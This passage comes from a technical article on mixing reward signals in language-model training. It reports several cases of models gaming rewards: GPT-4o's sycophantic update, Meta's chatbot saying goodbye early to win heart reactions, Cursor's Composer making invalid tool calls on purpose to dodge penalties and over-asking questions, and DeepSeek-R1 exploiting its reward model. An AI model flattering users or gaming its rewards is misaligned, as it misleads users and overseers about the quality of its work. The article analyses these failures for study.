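$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers.

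The mathematics of tilted policies shows what happens if several teachers apply to the same prompt. With weights that add up to one, the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities are proportional to $\prod_i\pi_i^{w_i}$. Suppose each teacher were the ideal policy for its own reward $r_i$, with the same starting model and the same $\beta$. The best student would then be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

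which is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. Blending a helpfulness teacher with a safety teacher on a risky prompt would therefore bring back the trade-offs of a sum. DeepSeek largely avoids blending, because the student is meant to learn mainly from the teacher that suits the prompt. This is routing with teachers in place of scorers. A conflict between helpfulness and safety on a single prompt then has to be resolved inside one specialist, as in Microsoft AI's recipe.

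Training specialist models can also let users choose between several trade-offs of brevity against thoroughness, instead of giving them all the same one. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty.

Other developers differ on whether to keep outcome rewards while merging specialist teachers into one student. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing the teacher by the prompt's domain and, by default, combining its signal with advantages from outcome rewards. The student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains. *Motif 3* (2026) also assigns each prompt to one teacher but turns off the outcome rewards and the KL penalty toward a reference model, so the chosen teacher provides the only feedback.

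Keeping outcome rewards lets the student surpass a teacher that is often wrong, but the relative scale of the two signals then matters again. The teacher's signal, when used as an advantage, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.25, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.5 and −1.61 when the teacher gives it 0.05. These values have no fixed range, whereas GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

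The simplest recipe uses only automatic scores instead of mixing them with learned ones. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on prompts that all have an automatic check of correctness, partly because noise from a reward model could dominate the updates. As a result, this stage cannot teach anything a program can't check.

### The recipes side by side

The table shows how five recipes handle each design choice. The DeepSeek-V4 entries describe the training of its specialists, and the routing entry also covers merging.

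| Model | Sources | Routing | Normalization | Combination rule | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (2022) | Preference model, rule model, automatic checks | Rule scores only for the chatbot's own turns | Running mean and standard deviation for each model | Sum | Average of the rule scores, as one term of the sum |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Helpfulness and safety reward models | Tags on risky prompts | Logit, then whitening | One score replaces the other | Safety score used on tagged prompts and for scores below 0.15 |
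| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Automatic checks, helpfulness and safety reward models | By dataset | GRPO, after adding | Sum within each type of prompt | Safety model scores safety prompts, including the reasoning |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | Reward model, AI judges, automatic checks | By task and data source | Priority rules avoid comparing scales | Gate, lexicographic order, or weighted mixture | Policy violation gets the minimum reward |
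| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Automatic checks, rubric-guided judge | By specialist, then by teacher | GRPO | Rewards tailored to each specialist | The account of post-training describes no separate safety score |

Of the recipes that describe a safety score, only Sparrow's adds it directly to a preference score. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 use either a helpfulness score or a safety score, and Microsoft AI puts safety first. Developers therefore seem to have concluded, in line with the controlled experiments, that high quality should not offset harm. This agreement is only suggestive, because few recipes are public and later developers had read the earlier ones.

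OpenAI has disclosed that it multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score when training GPT-5, but it has disclosed much less about later models. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, the company described the safeguards around the GPT-5.6 models in detail but did not disclose their training data or methods. Outsiders know that reinforcement learning rewarded the models' reasoning, but not whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. That is too little information to fill in a row of the table.

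## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Published recipes mostly describe reward mixtures that worked well enough to release. OpenAI has given the clearest public account of one that went wrong. When it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, it added a reward based on users' ratings, among other changes. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Release and rollback

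OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the model told a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

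OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

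A reward based on ratings can favor flattery directly, because people often like being agreed with, and it can also reduce the primary reward's influence. OpenAI thinks both probably happened. It also saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behavior. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

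The A/B test was a weak check on this change. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers were better. Measuring how often people returned would not have helped either, because users in the test were more likely to come back to the new version daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

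There are conflicting accounts of the expert testing. OpenAI said its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, people noticed something that the metrics did not detect.

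### How a new reward weakens the others

Adding a reward reduces the relative influence of every existing reward, even if their stated weights don't change. For example, if a developer starts with only a primary reward and adds an uncorrelated one with the same effective weight (stated weight times spread), the primary reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage falls from 1 to 0.71.

An invented example shows how this could lead to flattery. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the policy writes four responses, which are either frank or flattering and either plain or warm in tone. The primary reward gives +1 to frank responses and −1 to flattering ones, and its weight stays at 1. The developer considers three additions:

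- A tone reward gives +1 to warm responses and −1 to plain ones.
- A thumbs reward does the same, but also adds 0.5 for flattery and subtracts 0.5 for frankness.
- An enthusiasm reward gives +0.6 to flattering responses and −0.6 to frank ones.

These are the resulting GRPO advantages:

| Response | Primary only | With tone | With thumbs | With enthusiasm | With thumbs and enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
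| Frank, plain | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.45 | 1.00 | −1.09 |
| Frank, warm | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Flattering, plain | −1.00 | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Flattering, warm | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −1.00 | 1.09 |
| Average of frank responses | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The tone reward does not depend on whether a response is flattering, but it reduces the push toward frankness by 29%. The thumbs reward reduces it by 55%, and training now encourages warm flattery and discourages plain frankness.

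On its own, the enthusiasm reward shrinks the gap between frank and flattering responses, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which restores the gap to full size. A developer who tested this reward separately would therefore see no effect on the advantages. Combined with the thumbs reward, it makes flattery the better choice on average. This resembles OpenAI's account of changes that looked fine individually, although the thumbs signal is the only new reward OpenAI names. Memory and fresher data could have affected the model in other ways.

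How much a neutral reward weakens the others depends on the training method. Under a fixed KL penalty, each reward contributes a separate factor to the optimal policy's probabilities. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the primary reward alone makes a frank response about 7.4 times as likely as a flattering one. Adding the neutral tone reward leaves that ratio unchanged, while adding the thumbs reward cuts it to 2.7. In that setting, a new reward does harm only if it favors flattery. GRPO limits the size of the whole update, so even a neutral reward takes up part of it and leaves less for the others.

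The developer could compensate by increasing the primary reward's weight to about 2.6, which would bring the average advantage of frank responses back to 0.9 with the thumbs reward included. It could also add an anchor gate, which would count the thumbs reward only for responses that score high enough on the primary reward.

### What the case leaves open

OpenAI did not disclose the weights, the training algorithm, or how it normalized the rewards. It also published no ablation, which would compare the model with a version retrained without one of the changes. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the thumbs signal would have caused the problem by itself, or whether a smaller weight would have prevented it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked,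 which supports OpenAI's explanation, but they give no numbers.

The April changes probably caused only part of the flattery. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. The new reward may therefore have amplified an existing tendency.

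### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with behavior or personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early.

OpenAI first planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as another reward. In the invented example, adding a reward of +1 for frank responses and −1 for flattering ones to the primary and thumbs rewards would raise the average advantage of frank responses from 0.45 to 0.83.

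On an offline sycophancy test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The live results make it less likely that the model had merely learned to do well on the offline test. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

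### A controlled comparison at Meta

Meta has published something close to the missing ablation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart emoji, called a "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, changing only the weight on the predicted reaction and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

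| Weight on Love | Helpfulness's share of total weight | Change in helpfulness score | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | −4% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | −16% | +28% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell although its stated weight never changed. Han and colleagues explain that giving Love a larger share of the optimization leaves less for everything else. They generally found Love and helpfulness to be positively correlated, which fits this explanation better than a direct conflict between the two. Safety, which was negatively correlated with Love, also got worse in both versions.

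Love reactions are rare, about one per thousand messages, so the first increase is uncertain (95% interval roughly 1% to 19%). The second increase is much clearer (19% to 37%).

The version with the largest Love weight also learned to say goodbye before the user had finished, sometimes turn after turn. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

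As with GPT-4o, users' reactions would have favored the version with the problem. The predicted Love score looked like an excellent release test because it had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in reactions across ten earlier models, but none of those models had been trained directly on it. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy.

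Unlike in the dilution example, each reward in this experiment had its own set of prompts, so the Love reward took a share of the training rather than a share of each response's score. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the trick. They suggest that future work count Love only when the helpfulness score is high, which is a form of anchor gating, but they did not test it.

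### Other problems traced to a single reward

User feedback also caused trouble for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrained its model Composer on users' responses and released a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

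Cursor also found a loophole created by discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward's formula or weights for either case.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar problem, in which the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model while its performance on complex reasoning got worse. This helps explain why the final recipe used preference rewards only briefly.

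OpenAI later traced the source of another odd habit in much more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in other ChatGPT responses.

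To find the cause, OpenAI compared how each reward scored responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because it identifies a preference in one reward. A developer can run the same comparison for flattery or any other habit that is easy to detect.

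OpenAI applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, but it also affected responses to other prompts. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also used some of the model's own responses as examples for later supervised training, which could further reinforce the habit of mentioning them.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.
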